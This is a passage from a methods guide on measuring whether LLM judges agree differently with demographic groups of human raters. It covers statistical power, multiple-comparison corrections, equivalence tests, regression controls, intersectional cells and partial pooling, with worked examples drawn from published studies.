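Having more people rate fewer conversations each therefore takes about a third of the rating time, though recruitment costs more. Every group should still rate the same conversations. Steen and Markert's simulations support this approach. With the numbers of documents and scores held fixed, the chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply when only a few people supplied the scores.

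Homan, Korn and colleagues seem to disagree with Steen and Markert about how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. Steen and Markert found that one score per summary was better than several. Homan, Korn and colleagues found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few for a reliable test, and that as many as 100 ratings on fewer items could be better. The results probably differ because the studies compare different things. Steen and Markert compare average scores over all documents, so errors on individual documents cancel out. Homan, Korn and colleagues mainly compare models by their distance from each item's mean rating, which requires a precise mean for every item.

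Evaluators should therefore spread ratings over more items when measuring agreement with individual raters, and collect more ratings per item when measuring distance from a group's mean. Homan, Korn and colleagues also treat the ratings of each item as anonymous, so their results don't show how many different raters a group needs.

When the design is too complicated for a formula, the evaluator can use simulation instead. The evaluator fits a model to pilot data, uses it to generate thousands of artificial studies with a known gap, and counts how many times the gap is detected. A mixed-effects model requires separate estimates of how much raters vary and how much items vary, so the pilot needs several raters from each group who rate some of the same items.

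### Testing many groups at once

Testing ten groups at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive if there are no real gaps and the tests are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten p-values must be below 0.005.
- Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It controls the same risk as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer gaps.
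- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the gaps reported. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/10, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.002, 0.0054, 0.013 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, four gaps are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni's correction leaves one, Holm's leaves two, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves three.

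Prabhakaran and colleagues report results with and without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In DICES-350, six groups had a significant group association index before correction, but only white men did afterwards. Movva and colleagues used 99% ranges for their ten comparisons, which limits the chance of at least one false positive to 10%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. With Bonferroni's correction for ten comparisons, the multiplier in the formula rises from 2.80 to 3.65. The minimum detectable gap for 11 raters against 101 rises from 0.095 to 0.124, and the number of raters needed to detect a gap of 0.03 rises from 200 to about 340 per group. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, correcting for comparisons between every pair of 37 models raised the minimum detectable difference from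 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations with a sample of 100.

Researchers disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons. García-Pérez argues that tests need no correction if each supports a separate claim. That is reasonable for one or two comparisons that the evaluator named in advance. But an auditor who tests ten groups and reports the largest gap has chosen it because it was extreme, and should correct for all ten tests. The best way to limit the loss of statistical power is to choose a few main comparisons before collecting data, apply Holm's correction to those, and label everything else exploratory.

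A large gap between groups may not be statistically significant if one group has few relevant items. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) tested whether a TikTok moderation system treated videos in different languages equally. It wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe videos whose language the software couldn't identify (16.7%), and 4 of 46 safe English ones (8.7%). The gap of 8 percentage points exceeded the 5-point minimum they had set for reporting, but it wasn't significant even before Holm's correction. One fewer mistake among the 12 would have put that rate below the English one. The unidentified-language group had 74 videos, but only the 12 safe ones counted towards this rate. An evaluator who measures a judge's errors only on safe items should base the sample-size calculation on the number of safe items, not on the whole dataset.

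### When no significant gap means no important gap

A study may find no significant gap because the gap is small or because the study has too few raters or items to detect it. Movva and colleagues said their result didn't rule out meaningful differences. Schäfer and colleagues cite that study as revealing "significant demographic disparities" in how well GPT-4 correlates with different groups, although none of its ten results was significant. Citing it as proof that GPT-4 agrees equally with every group would be just as wrong.

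To show that a gap is small enough to ignore, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses the largest tolerable gap in either direction. One test then checks whether the gap is significantly below the upper limit, and another checks whether it is significantly above the lower limit. If both succeed at the 5% level, the groups are equivalent for the study's purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the limits.

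Suppose two groups of raters count as equivalent if their average correlations with the judge differ by no more than 0.05. With 11 raters in one group and 101 in the other, the 90% interval extends 0.056 either side of the observed gap, so the study could not show equivalence even if the observed gap were zero. With 100 raters in each group, the interval extends only 0.025 either side, so an observed gap of up to 0.025 would show equivalence.

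If the true gap is zero, about 79 raters per group give an 80% chance of showing that it is within 0.05, and about 218 are needed for 0.03. A true gap above zero requires more. The same results can lead to different conclusions from the two kinds of test:

| Raters in each group | Observed gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.10 | Inconclusive |
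| 100 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.03 | No significant gap, and any gap is tolerable |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.10 | A gap larger than the limit |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.006 to 0.024 | 0.007 to 0.023 | A real gap, but a tolerable one |

The limit should depend on how the judge will be used. If a judge screens 100,000 comments a month, a gap of 3 percentage points in decision consistency means it contradicts one group on 3,000 more comments a month than the other. Evaluators can discuss whether that number is acceptable more easily than they can discuss a difference between correlations.

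Choosing the smallest effect of interest involves some judgment. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) chose 0.15 standard deviations, equal to a 25% reduction in how much a model changed people's minds, and acknowledged that the number had no scientific justification. Stating the number still lets readers disagree with it. The paper also says that the minimum detectable effect was a planning target, not a summary of the study's power after data collection. For a finished study, the interval around the observed gap is more informative.

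*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applied an equivalence test to language models that replaced human raters. The model passed on film ratings but failed on judgments of whether statements were true, even though replacing a human with the model barely changed Krippendorff's alpha on either task. The effect of the replacement depended more on which person was replaced in the truthfulness task than in the film task, so nearly identical averages are not enough to show equivalence.

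Diedenhofen and Musch's software can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between a judge's correlations with two groups' mean ratings, and compare it with a limit chosen in advance. Like Steiger's test, that interval doesn't account for the number of raters in each group. An evaluator who wants to claim that a judge treats two groups equally should use an interval computed by resampling both raters and items.

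## Separating group membership from item difficulty and rater habits

A gap in agreement between groups that is too large to be due to chance can still arise because one group rated harder items. Suppose a judge matches raters in both groups on 90% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of group A's items are easy and 40% of group B's items are, the judge agrees with A on 84% of items and with B on 72%, a 12-point gap.

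The remedy is to use the same mix of items for both groups:

standardised agreement = sum over item types of (share of that type in a common mix × judge's agreement with the group on that type)

If 60% of the common mix is easy, the figure for both groups is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, and the gap disappears.

It doesn't disappear if the judge also matches group B less often on items of the same type:

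| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 90% | 86% | 4 |
| Hard items | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| All items, in the mix each group rated | 84% | 66.8% | 17.2 |
| All items, in a common mix (60% easy) | 78% | 73.2% | 4.8 |

About 12 points of the 17-point gap come from differences in the items, and about 5 remain when the groups are compared on a common mix of easy and hard items. The adjusted gap depends on that mix, ranging from 4 points if all the items are easy to 6 if all are hard. The most useful mix is the one the judge will evaluate in practice.

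Pfohl, Harris and colleagues recommend a version of this method for predictive models in general (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, 2025). They reweight the whole population to match one group's mix of cases, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. This fails when hardly any cases of a given type come from other groups. The reweighted population then consists almost entirely of the group itself, so the comparison shows no gap even if there is one. An evaluator should first check that both groups rated enough items of each type.

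A judge can still be flawed when the adjusted gap is zero. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish cases that are hard for any model from cases that this model handles badly. A judge may do badly on "hard" comments because it misreads their dialect. If group B's users mostly see comments in that dialect, the raw gap describes their experience better than the adjusted one.

Items can also differ in ways other than difficulty. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' general strictness predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. A group that rated more comments about Muslims could get a different agreement figure for that reason alone. Comparing groups only on items that both rated accounts for all such differences, but it may leave few items in a sparse design.

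### The one gap that recurred in five datasets

Alipour and colleagues tested whether gaps between demographic groups persist across datasets, and whether features of the items and raters account for them. They combined about 220,000 ratings of offensive or hateful text from five datasets. Their three main models were GPT-4o mini, Solar (a small open-weight model) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model answered the same question as the human raters, then briefly explained its label.

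These are GPT-4o mini's correlations with the mean ratings of Black and white raters:

| Dataset | Ratings | Ratings per item | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3,349 | 5.3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,174 | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality, hate speech | 4,417 | 14.8 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 12,088 | 8.1 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
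| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 109,349 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

All three models correlated less with Black raters than with white raters in every dataset, and no other gap was as consistent. The models correlated better with women in four datasets but better with men in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. GPT-4o mini correlated less with Hispanic raters than with white raters in two datasets and more in a third. It also correlated less with Asian raters than with white raters in all four datasets that included them, but the difference in NLPositionality was only 0.01.

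The five matching results are less conclusive than they look, because Black raters were a minority in every dataset and noise in a smaller group's mean tends to lower its correlation with the judge. The results also depend on how each group's ratings are summarized. When Alipour and colleagues used each group's majority label instead of its mean, Gemini's correlations in Annotators with Attitudes were 0.85 with Black raters and 0.84 with white raters. Black raters make up a third of that dataset, the largest share in any of the datasets.

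### What happened when they added controls

Alipour and colleagues then analysed individual ratings, which avoids the noise in group means. They recorded whether the judge gave exactly the same label as the rater, which happened about 60% of the time. One regression predicted a match from the rater's gender and ethnicity and the dataset. Another added these controls:

- Item difficulty, meaning how evenly the item's raters spread their answers over the possible labels.
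- Rater sensitivity, meaning how offensive the rater found the item compared with its other raters.
- Within-group agreement, meaning how close the rater's label was to the mean label of their own gender or ethnic group on that item.
- The rater's own label, to allow for a judge that simply calls most things offensive. (Parts of the paper describe this control as the item's label instead.)

For GPT-4o mini, adding the controls raised the pseudo-R², a measure of how well a regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, from 0.015 to 0.213. The 0.015 includes differences between datasets, so the demographic attributes alone explained less than that.

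The regression coefficients are changes in log-odds, which are easier to understand as percentage points. If the judge matches a rater with probability p, and a coefficient b applies, the new probability is:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ln[p/(1 − p)] + b))

The coefficient for Black raters in the regression with controls is −0.118. Starting from 60%, the log-odds fall from 0.405 to 0.287, which corresponds to 57.1%, a drop of 2.9 points. The other coefficients convert in the same way:

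| Change in the rater or item | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white | −1.7 points | −2.9 points |
| Asian instead of white | −4.3 | −3.1 |
| Hispanic instead of white | +1.2 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Woman instead of man | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Greater item difficulty | | −39 |
| Greater rater sensitivity | | +11 |
| Closer agreement with own ethnic group | | +6 |
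| Closer agreement with own gender | | +5 |
| A more offensive label | | +30 |

For the last five rows, the change is two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a low value and a high one.

The demographic gaps are much smaller than the effects of the controls, but they do not disappear, and their size depends on the model. With the controls, Gemini's gap between Black and white raters was under one point and not significant, while Solar's coefficient more than doubled, from −0.073 to −0.177. Alipour and colleagues ran three other models on two of the datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Black raters less often than white raters with or without controls. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B matched Black raters more often than white raters without controls, but matched both groups about equally when the controls were added. The racial gap is therefore less consistent in exact matches than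 in correlations.

The gap between two groups can be large even when group membership has a low pseudo-R², because a small group can't explain much of the variation in a whole dataset, however rarely the judge agrees with it. For example, if a judge matched 60% of group A's ratings and 40% of group B's, and B supplied a tenth of the ratings, the pseudo-R² would be only about 0.011 on the most common definition.

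The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the regression treats all the ratings as independent. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which supplied half the ratings, 280 people gave an average of about 390 each. Black raters account for 4% of that dataset, which would be about a dozen people.

### The regression to run

A mixed-effects regression avoids that problem. Each row of data is one rating, and the outcome is whether the judge matched it:

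log-odds of a match = intercept + group + item type + rater effect + item effect

The last two terms are random effects. The model gives every rater and every item its own adjustment and assumes that the adjustments follow a bell curve around zero. Raters who are unusually hard to match widen the margin of error for their group, as they should. The item effect accounts for difficulty without a separate measure of it.

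When an item has only two or three ratings, the regression shrinks the item's estimated effect strongly towards zero, so it corrects only partly for one group having rated harder items. The regression should therefore also include item type. If the gap between groups in their agreement with the judge varies from item to item, the evaluator should let the group effect vary by item. Otherwise, the margin of error will be too narrow for a claim about new items.

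For a rating scale, the outcome can be the distance between the judge's rating and the rater's, which makes the coefficients easier to read. The 0.22-point gap that Schäfer and colleagues found between Black and white raters came from such a regression, on 4,500 offensiveness ratings. These are some of its estimates for GPT-4o:

| Estimate | Value | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | 0.22 (standard error 0.06) | GPT-4o is 0.22 points further from a Black rater than from a white rater of the same age, gender, occupation and education |
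| Intercept | 0.45 | The predicted distance for an employed white man without a high school diploma, aged zero, so of no practical interest |
| Standard deviation of item effects | 0.44 | About two-thirds of items are within 0.44 points of the typical distance |
| Standard deviation of rater effects | 0.23 | The same for raters, after allowing for their attributes |
| Variation explained by attributes | 1.4% | Attributes are a poor guide to any single rating |
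| Variation explained by attributes, raters and items | 31.6% | Most of the explained variation comes from particular raters and items |

The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from about 0.10 to 0.34. The estimated gap between Black and white raters is almost as large as the standard deviation of rater effects. The model therefore implies a 75% chance that GPT-4o is further, on average, from a Black rater than from a white rater with the same other attributes. This difference is substantial, even though the attributes explain only 1.4% of the variation.

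Coefficients from a logistic regression, which models yes-or-no outcomes, can grow in magnitude when the evaluator adds a control unrelated to group membership. Suppose groups A and B each rate equal numbers of easy and hard items. The judge matches A on 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, and B on 85.7% and 40%. The group coefficient is −0.32 without a control for difficulty and −0.41 with one, although the gap in agreement is 7.1 points either way. This may explain some of the growth in Alipour and colleagues' coefficient for Black raters. Evaluators should use the fitted model to predict every rating twice, once as if it came from each group, and report the average difference in percentage points.

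The same kind of model is useful for more than comparing groups. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies it to AI benchmarks to estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

### When a control removes part of the gap itself

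In *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, Ho (2025) advises researchers to adjust for confounders but generally not for mediators, the variables through which a cause has its effect. The mix of items each group rated is a confounder here, because the evaluator could have given the same people different items. Sensitivity to offence, however, can be a mediator. If members of a group take offence more readily because they have more often been the target, their sensitivity is part of the viewpoint the evaluator set out to measure.

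There is good evidence that sensitivity differs between groups. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021), women labelled 16.4% of the Wikipedia comments rated by both groups as toxic, and men labelled 12.1%. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Black raters' odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of white raters. The paper attributes this to experience of discrimination but did not test that explanation.

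*Not always towards the null*, a paper on epidemiological methods, calls the result of adjusting for a mediator overadjustment bias. It can make a gap look smaller or larger. In this hypothetical example, group B is more sensitive than group A, and the figures are differences in match rate, in percentage points:

| | Effect of B's greater sensitivity | Effect of everything else | Raw gap | Gap after controlling for sensitivity |
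|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | −6 | −2 | −8 | −2 |
| Strict judge | +3 | −5 | −2 | −5 |

With the lenient judge, the control hides most of the problem because the judge misses what group B objects to. Sensitive raters match the strict judge more often, and the control removes that advantage. The strict-judge case resembles Alipour and colleagues' data, where more sensitive raters matched the judge more often and adding the controls widened the gap for Black raters.

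The same problem arises with education and occupation. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* cites the argument that, in a racially stratified society, a person's social position is partly a consequence of race. Comparing Black and white raters with equal education may therefore leave out part of the actual difference between the groups.

A single sensitivity score may also miss how groups differ, because raters with the same average severity can object to different comments. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed nearly 45,000 ratings from the Measuring Hate Speech data, all of comments about people of colour. White raters gave slightly higher hate speech scores on average, but raters of colour responded more to material that depends on context, such as arguments in Spanish within a community.

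### Controls built from the outcome

Alipour and colleagues measured difficulty using the same labels that the judge has to match. Since no judge can match raters who disagree with each other, some of the 39-point effect of difficulty follows from how it was measured. The measure also depends on who rated the item. Two white raters might agree about a comment, making it "easy", while a white rater and a Black rater might disagree about the same comment, making it "hard". Controlling for difficulty then attributes a difference between the groups to the text.

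Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to which items are hard for a judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimated how hard summaries were to rate for people and for language models, after allowing for the summaries' quality. The two estimates correlated at only 0.28. A control based on human disagreement will therefore miss much of what makes an item hard for the judge. It's better to use features that don't depend on the ratings, such as topic, length, dialect or the group a comment targets, or to measure disagreement among a separate set of raters.

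Within-group agreement compares each rater with a group mean that includes the rater's own label, which inflates agreement most in small groups. If only one Black rater saw an item, that person's label is the group's mean, so the rater appears to agree perfectly with the group. Most Black raters in the two largest datasets, which supplied 91% of the ratings, were probably in this position. In the regression, higher within-group agreement predicts more frequent matches with the judge, so when these raters match the judge less often than predicted, the shortfall lowers the coefficient for their ethnicity. This may have helped make the coefficients for Black and Hispanic raters more negative, though the one for Asian raters moved the other way. Leaving each rater out of their own group's mean would fix the problem, but it requires at least two raters from the group on each item.

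The rater's own label is the most troublesome variable to control for, because a match is defined by whether that label equals the judge's. Suppose a judge calls every comment offensive, while group A labels 60% of comments offensive and group B labels 50%. The judge matches A 10 percentage points more often. But in both groups it matches every "offensive" rating and no "not offensive" rating, so controlling for the label removes the gap completely. Reporting the match rate separately for each label shows more clearly whether the judge misses more of what one group finds offensive.

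Sensitivity has a similar flaw when it is a rank among the two or three people who rated the same item. An evaluator can estimate it from each rater's other items instead. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the Measuring Hate Speech data, estimated each rater's severity from all their answers, with a reliability of 94%. Using other items makes the measure less circular, but controlling for it would still remove a real difference between groups.

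### Reporting raw and adjusted gaps together

No single adjusted figure answers every question about a gap, so evaluators should report the raw gap beside each adjusted one and explain what the adjustment holds equal:

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw gap | How much less often did the judge agree with group B on the items each group rated? |
| Gap on a common mix of items | How much less often would it agree with B if both groups rated the same kinds of items? |
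| Gap on a common mix, also controlling for sensitivity | How much less often would it agree with members of B than with equally sensitive members of A? |
| Gap for each label | Does it miss more of what B finds offensive, or wrongly flag more of what B finds harmless? |

For most decisions about a judge, the best main figure is the gap in agreement between groups on the same mix of items. Controlling for rater sensitivity helps explain a gap, but a small gap after that adjustment doesn't justify dismissing a large raw one. If the groups will encounter different items in real use, the evaluator should also calculate each group's agreement on the mix its members are expected to see, because that reflects what they will experience.

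The evaluator should fix both the controls and the measure of agreement before seeing the judge's results, since four optional controls allow 16 different regressions.

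## Breaking agreement down by two or more attributes at once

A regression with one term for race and another for gender assumes that the gap between Black and white raters is the same among women as among men. If it isn't, the regression can miss a group that the judge matches badly.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined "intersectionality" in 1989 to describe a similar oversight in American discrimination law. One of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so when it later laid off the workers with the least seniority, Black women lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although all of them were white. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine claims of sex and race discrimination. As Homan and colleagues summarise the argument, people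 with several marginalised identities can have experiences that people who share only one of them do not.

### A gap that the separate figures hide

An intersectional cell, or cell for short, is the raters who share values on two or more attributes, such as Black women. Suppose 100 people rate the same comments, and the judge matches their ratings at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
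| White | 74% (40 raters) | 78% (40 raters) | 76% |
| Black | 82% (14 raters) | 62% (6 raters) | 76% |
| Both | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The judge agrees with Black women 14 percentage points less often than with the average rater, yet its agreement rates with Black raters, white raters, men and women all round to 76%. Six of the 46 women are Black, too few to noticeably change the rate for women, and the judge's high agreement with Black men offsets its low agreement with Black women in the rate for Black raters.

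A partial offset can also mislead. If the judge matched 76% of Black men's ratings instead of 82%, the figure for Black raters would be 72%, and a 14-point shortfall would look like a 4-point one.

An interaction is the part of a cell's result that the separate effects of its attributes don't explain. Here the judge matches white women 4 percentage points more often than white men. If gender made the same difference among Black raters, the judge would match Black women 86% of the time. It actually matches them 62% of the time, so the interaction is −24 percentage points.

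### How fast the cells empty

Each added attribute divides the raters into smaller groups. The table below gives the average group size for the 251 raters in DEMO's offensiveness task. These averages understate the problem for small groups, so the last two columns give estimates of how many Black and Asian women share any one combination of the other attributes, assuming that each racial group splits evenly by gender, education and age.

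| Attributes combined | Cells | Average raters per cell | Black women | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, race | 6 | 42 | 16 | 10 |
| Gender, race, education | 18 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Gender, race, education, age | 144 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The number of ratings per comment falls too. Comments in this dataset have an average of about 1.1 ratings from Black raters, so they have about 0.55 from Black women. If raters received comments at random, nearly six in ten comments have no rating from a Black woman, and most of the others have only one.

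A representative sample would need about 760 people to include 50 Black women, and about 1,270 to include 50 Asian women. Recruiting 50 people for each of the six race and gender cells takes only 300 people.

Even then, an interaction is harder to detect than a simple gap, because it combines the errors of four cells. With 50 raters in each cell and the rater SD of 0.107 from DICES-350, the smallest detectable gap between Black and white raters, with both sexes combined, is 0.042, while the smallest detectable interaction is 0.085. Detecting an interaction of 0.042 would take four times as many raters.

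### What studies have found for race and gender together

Sun and colleagues reported results on POPQUORN by race and by gender, but not in combination. Alipour and colleagues say in one place that agreement was best with white people and with women, and in another that it was best with white women. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For example, on the same dataset, the small open-weight model Solar correlated slightly better with women than with men, and better with white raters than with Black or Asian raters, but among white raters it correlated better with men (0.42) than with women (0.38). These differences between the sexes are small enough to be chance.

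Occhipinti and colleagues combined attributes in pairs, mainly to test prompts that name two attributes. They stopped at two because narrower groups had too few raters per text to give a stable distribution.

Alipour and colleagues calculated correlations for race and gender together and found more variable results than for either attribute alone. These are GPT-4o mini's correlations with the mean ratings of six cells:

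| Dataset | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | | | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| NLPositionality, hate speech | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.52 | 0.44 | | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

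White women had the highest agreement with the judge in four datasets, and Hispanic women had the highest in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, at 0.62. White women's lead is weak evidence that the judge favours them, because they are probably also the largest cell in several of these datasets, and larger cells have less noisy means.

The POPQUORN row shows that breaking agreement down by gender alone can hide opposite differences within racial groups. Across all races, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.03 higher with women than with men. The correlation with women was 0.20 higher than with men among Black raters, but 0.07 lower among Asian raters.

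Noise in the mean ratings doesn't easily explain the difference between Black men and Black women. If the assumptions used earlier for this dataset hold and each sex supplied half of the Black raters' ratings, noise alone would give both groups a correlation of about 0.45. The correlation for Black women is close to that, at 0.48, but for Black men it is only 0.28. The low correlation for Black raters on POPQUORN may therefore be due more to men than to women.

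But the dataset has only about 16 Black men. If four of them had answered at random, the expected correlation would fall to about 0.34. The other two main models also correlated less with Black men than with Black women on POPQUORN, but those correlations use the same ratings from the same few people. Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black men and Black women rated the comments equally harshly, so average ratings alone would not have revealed any difference.

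The empty cell in the last row also affects the comparison between Black and white raters. The Social Bias Inference Corpus paper acknowledges that almost none of the corpus's raters are Black men, so the result for "Black raters" is in effect a result for Black women. GPT-4o mini correlated less with women than with men in that dataset, so part of the gap between Black and white raters may come from gender. The gap is 0.14 when Black raters are compared with all white raters, and 0.11 when they are compared with white women only.

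The most consistent pattern is that GPT-4o mini and Gemini correlated less with Asian women than with Asian men. The difference was 0.01 to 0.08 and appeared in all four datasets that include them, even though both models usually correlated better with women. Solar showed this pattern in only one of the four. It should be tested in a study with equal numbers of ratings from each race and gender group. None of Movva and colleagues' ten race and gender groups stood out, but the groups were too small to settle the question.

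Larger pools of raters make it possible to combine three attributes. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) combined age, gender and world region, using offensiveness ratings from more than 4,000 people. Their ten largest cells had 123 to 169 raters each. For each of four small open-weight models, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from people's answers, and built a profile of the model from the texts where its label matched no human's. They then calculated the share of each cell that was among the 25% of raters most similar to that profile. A cell as similar to the profile as the whole pool would score 25%.

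With profiles from three other datasets, the lowest score was always about 22%, for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, and the highest about 29%, for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues call the pattern robust and suggest that it comes from the models' training text.

Both scores are weak evidence because each is only about one standard error from 25%. The standard errors are 3.3 points for the group of 169 raters and 3.8 points for the group of 133. With ten cells, the highest and lowest scores would usually be at least this far from 25% by chance. The scores barely changed across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but every combination used the same raters, so the combinations don't independently confirm the result. When the profile came from the same dataset as the raters, the score for the young African men ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model.

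### A multilevel model of safety ratings

Homan and colleagues studied intersections in human ratings, without a judge. They analysed how 252 people rated 1,340 chatbot conversations, coding each answer as safe, unsure or unsafe, in that order. Their main model was:

safety rating = race × (gender + age + education + phase) + rater effect + conversation effect

The multiplication sign means that the effects of gender, age, education and phase can differ by race. Phase is the round of data collection, and it is included because the three rounds used partly different people and conversations. The rater and conversation effects work as in the mixed-effects regression described earlier.

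The model is Bayesian, which means that it uses the data to update a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before the data are taken into account. Each estimate comes with a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model and prior are right.

The published estimates imply these chances that a typical college-educated rater would call a typical conversation from the first phase unsafe:

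| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 13% |
| Black | 6% | 6% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| South Asian | 13% | 34% |

Women were more likely than men to call a conversation unsafe among white and South Asian raters, but less likely among East Asian raters. A model without an interaction between gender and race would estimate the same gender effect for every race.

Homan and colleagues describe the intersection of race and gender as strong, but most of the seven interactions between them have limited support. Only the one for East Asian women has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and the study had 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined. The interaction for South Asian women has a 94% chance of being positive. Adding all the interactions raised the share of variation explained by the attributes and phase from 28.1% to 29.7%. When rater and conversation effects were also included,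 the share explained was 60.4% with or without the interactions.

Estimates for the smallest cells can be very uncertain. The paper reports that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to call content unsafe, with a credible interval from 0.79 to 15.71. That estimate comes from splitting ten Indigenous raters by education. For East Asian raters whose education was "other", the estimated ratio is 0.99, with an interval from 0.05 to 23. That is roughly what a model returns when a cell has almost no data and the estimate comes from the prior. The software prints a number for every cell, so the evaluator has to check how many raters each cell contains.

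### Changing the outcome to agreement with the judge

To study agreement instead of safety ratings, the evaluator can adapt the earlier regression, which predicts whether the judge matches a rating, by adding an effect for each cell:

log-odds of a match = intercept + race + gender + cell effect + rater effect + item effect

In brms, the R package that Homan and colleagues used, this is:

`match ~ race + gender + (1 | race:gender) + (1 | rater_id) + (1 | item_id)`

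The outcome is yes or no, so the evaluator should also select the package's Bernoulli family.

Homan and colleagues estimated each interaction as a separate coefficient with a wide prior, which lets a tiny cell keep an extreme value. The important change here is to use partial pooling, which assumes that the cell effects follow a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width. If most cells are close to what race and gender predict, the model pulls an extreme result from a few raters toward that prediction, since the result is probably partly luck.

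### Partial pooling by hand

Suppose the seven raters in a cell have an average correlation of 0.40 with the judge, compared with 0.55 for all raters. The standard deviation between raters in the same cell is 0.107, and the standard deviation between the true averages of cells is 0.03. The weight on the cell's own data is:

weight = between-cell variance / (between-cell variance + rater variance / number of raters)

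= 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.107²/7) = 0.0009 / 0.0025 ≈ 0.35

The estimate combines the cell's own average with the overall one:

0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50

Pooling removes about two-thirds of the apparent gap, because an average of seven raters is noisy and the cells rarely differ by much. If the assumptions are right, pooling reduces the typical error across many such cells from 0.040 for the raw average to 0.024.

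The hand calculation pulls the cell's estimate toward the overall average, while the regression pulls it toward the value that race and gender predict, which is usually better. If the other data predicted 0.47 for this cell, the regression's estimate would be about 0.45 instead of 0.50.

The strongest objection to pooling is that it can hide a small group that really differs. If the seven raters come from a cell whose true average is 0.40, the pooled estimate will be about 0.10 too high on average. An auditor looking for harm to a small group could reasonably object to a method that assumes the group is probably like everyone else.

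Evaluators can answer part of this objection by publishing the raw average beside the pooled one, with an interval for each, and by showing how the result changes with the assumed spread between cells:

| Assumed SD between cells | Weight on the cell's own data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
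| 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| No pooling | 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 |

The prior has a lot of influence because a study with four or six cells can't estimate the spread between them precisely. In this example, only the smallest assumed spread makes the gap compatible with zero.

The evaluator should also check whether the raw result is plausible under the model. If the SD between cells is 0.03, the raw average of a seven-rater cell should typically be within about 0.05 of the overall average. This cell's average is 0.15 away, about three times as far, which is rare enough to suggest that the assumed spread is too small, or that one cell differs sharply while the rest are alike, a pattern that a bell curve describes badly.

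The real solution is to recruit more raters. With 28 people in the cell, the weight on their own data rises to 0.69, and with 70 it rises to 0.85. If their average is still 0.40, the estimate is 0.45 with 28 people and 0.42 with 70.

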